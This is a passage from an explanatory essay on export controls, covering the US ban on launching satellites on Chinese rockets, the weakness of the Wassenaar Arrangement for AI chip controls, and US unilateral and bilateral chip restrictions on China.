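The ban kept most Western satellites off Chinese rockets and cost China launch revenue. Its effect on Chinese missiles is unknown. China's Long March rockets flew from August 1996 to August 2009 without a failed launch, but that record could reflect Loral's advice, China's own work or both.

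The closest parallel today is the American claim to control exports of foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American parts. This gives ASML a reason to replace those parts, as Thales Alenia tried to do, but a light source made in San Diego would be much harder to replace than a few electronic components. Reversing the satellite rule took 15 years, which is also a reason for caution about writing chip limits into law, since chips change faster than satellites.

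### Why Wassenaar has not controlled AI chips

CoCom ended in March 1994, after its members stopped agreeing on which countries to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. It has more than 40 members, including Russia, and keeps lists of arms and civilian goods with military uses. Members exchange information about sales and refusals, but each decides on its own licences. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that members can no longer veto each other's sales, as they could in CoCom, and that one member may sell what another has just refused to sell.

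Wassenaar's members can still agree on useful technical limits. They adopted the 2006 computer measure before the United States did, and in 2019 they agreed to control some software and know-how for making advanced chips. But changes to the lists need consensus, and Western officials have blamed Russia for blocking new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The AI chip controls are also aimed mainly at China, whereas Wassenaar is not directed against any country. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not a member.

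The United States therefore imposed its 2022 chip controls alone and negotiated separately with the Netherlands and Japan. In September 2024 it began exempting countries from some new controls on quantum computers and chipmaking tools if they adopted matching rules. This approach avoids a Russian veto, but each participating government can still change its policy on its own.

A new CoCom for chips would be harder to maintain than the original, because Western companies sold fairly little to the Soviet Union, while China is one of ASML's largest markets. The United States would also be bound by any unanimity rule. If CoCom's rules had applied to AI chips in January 2026, it would have needed Dutch and Japanese consent before it could sell China the H200.
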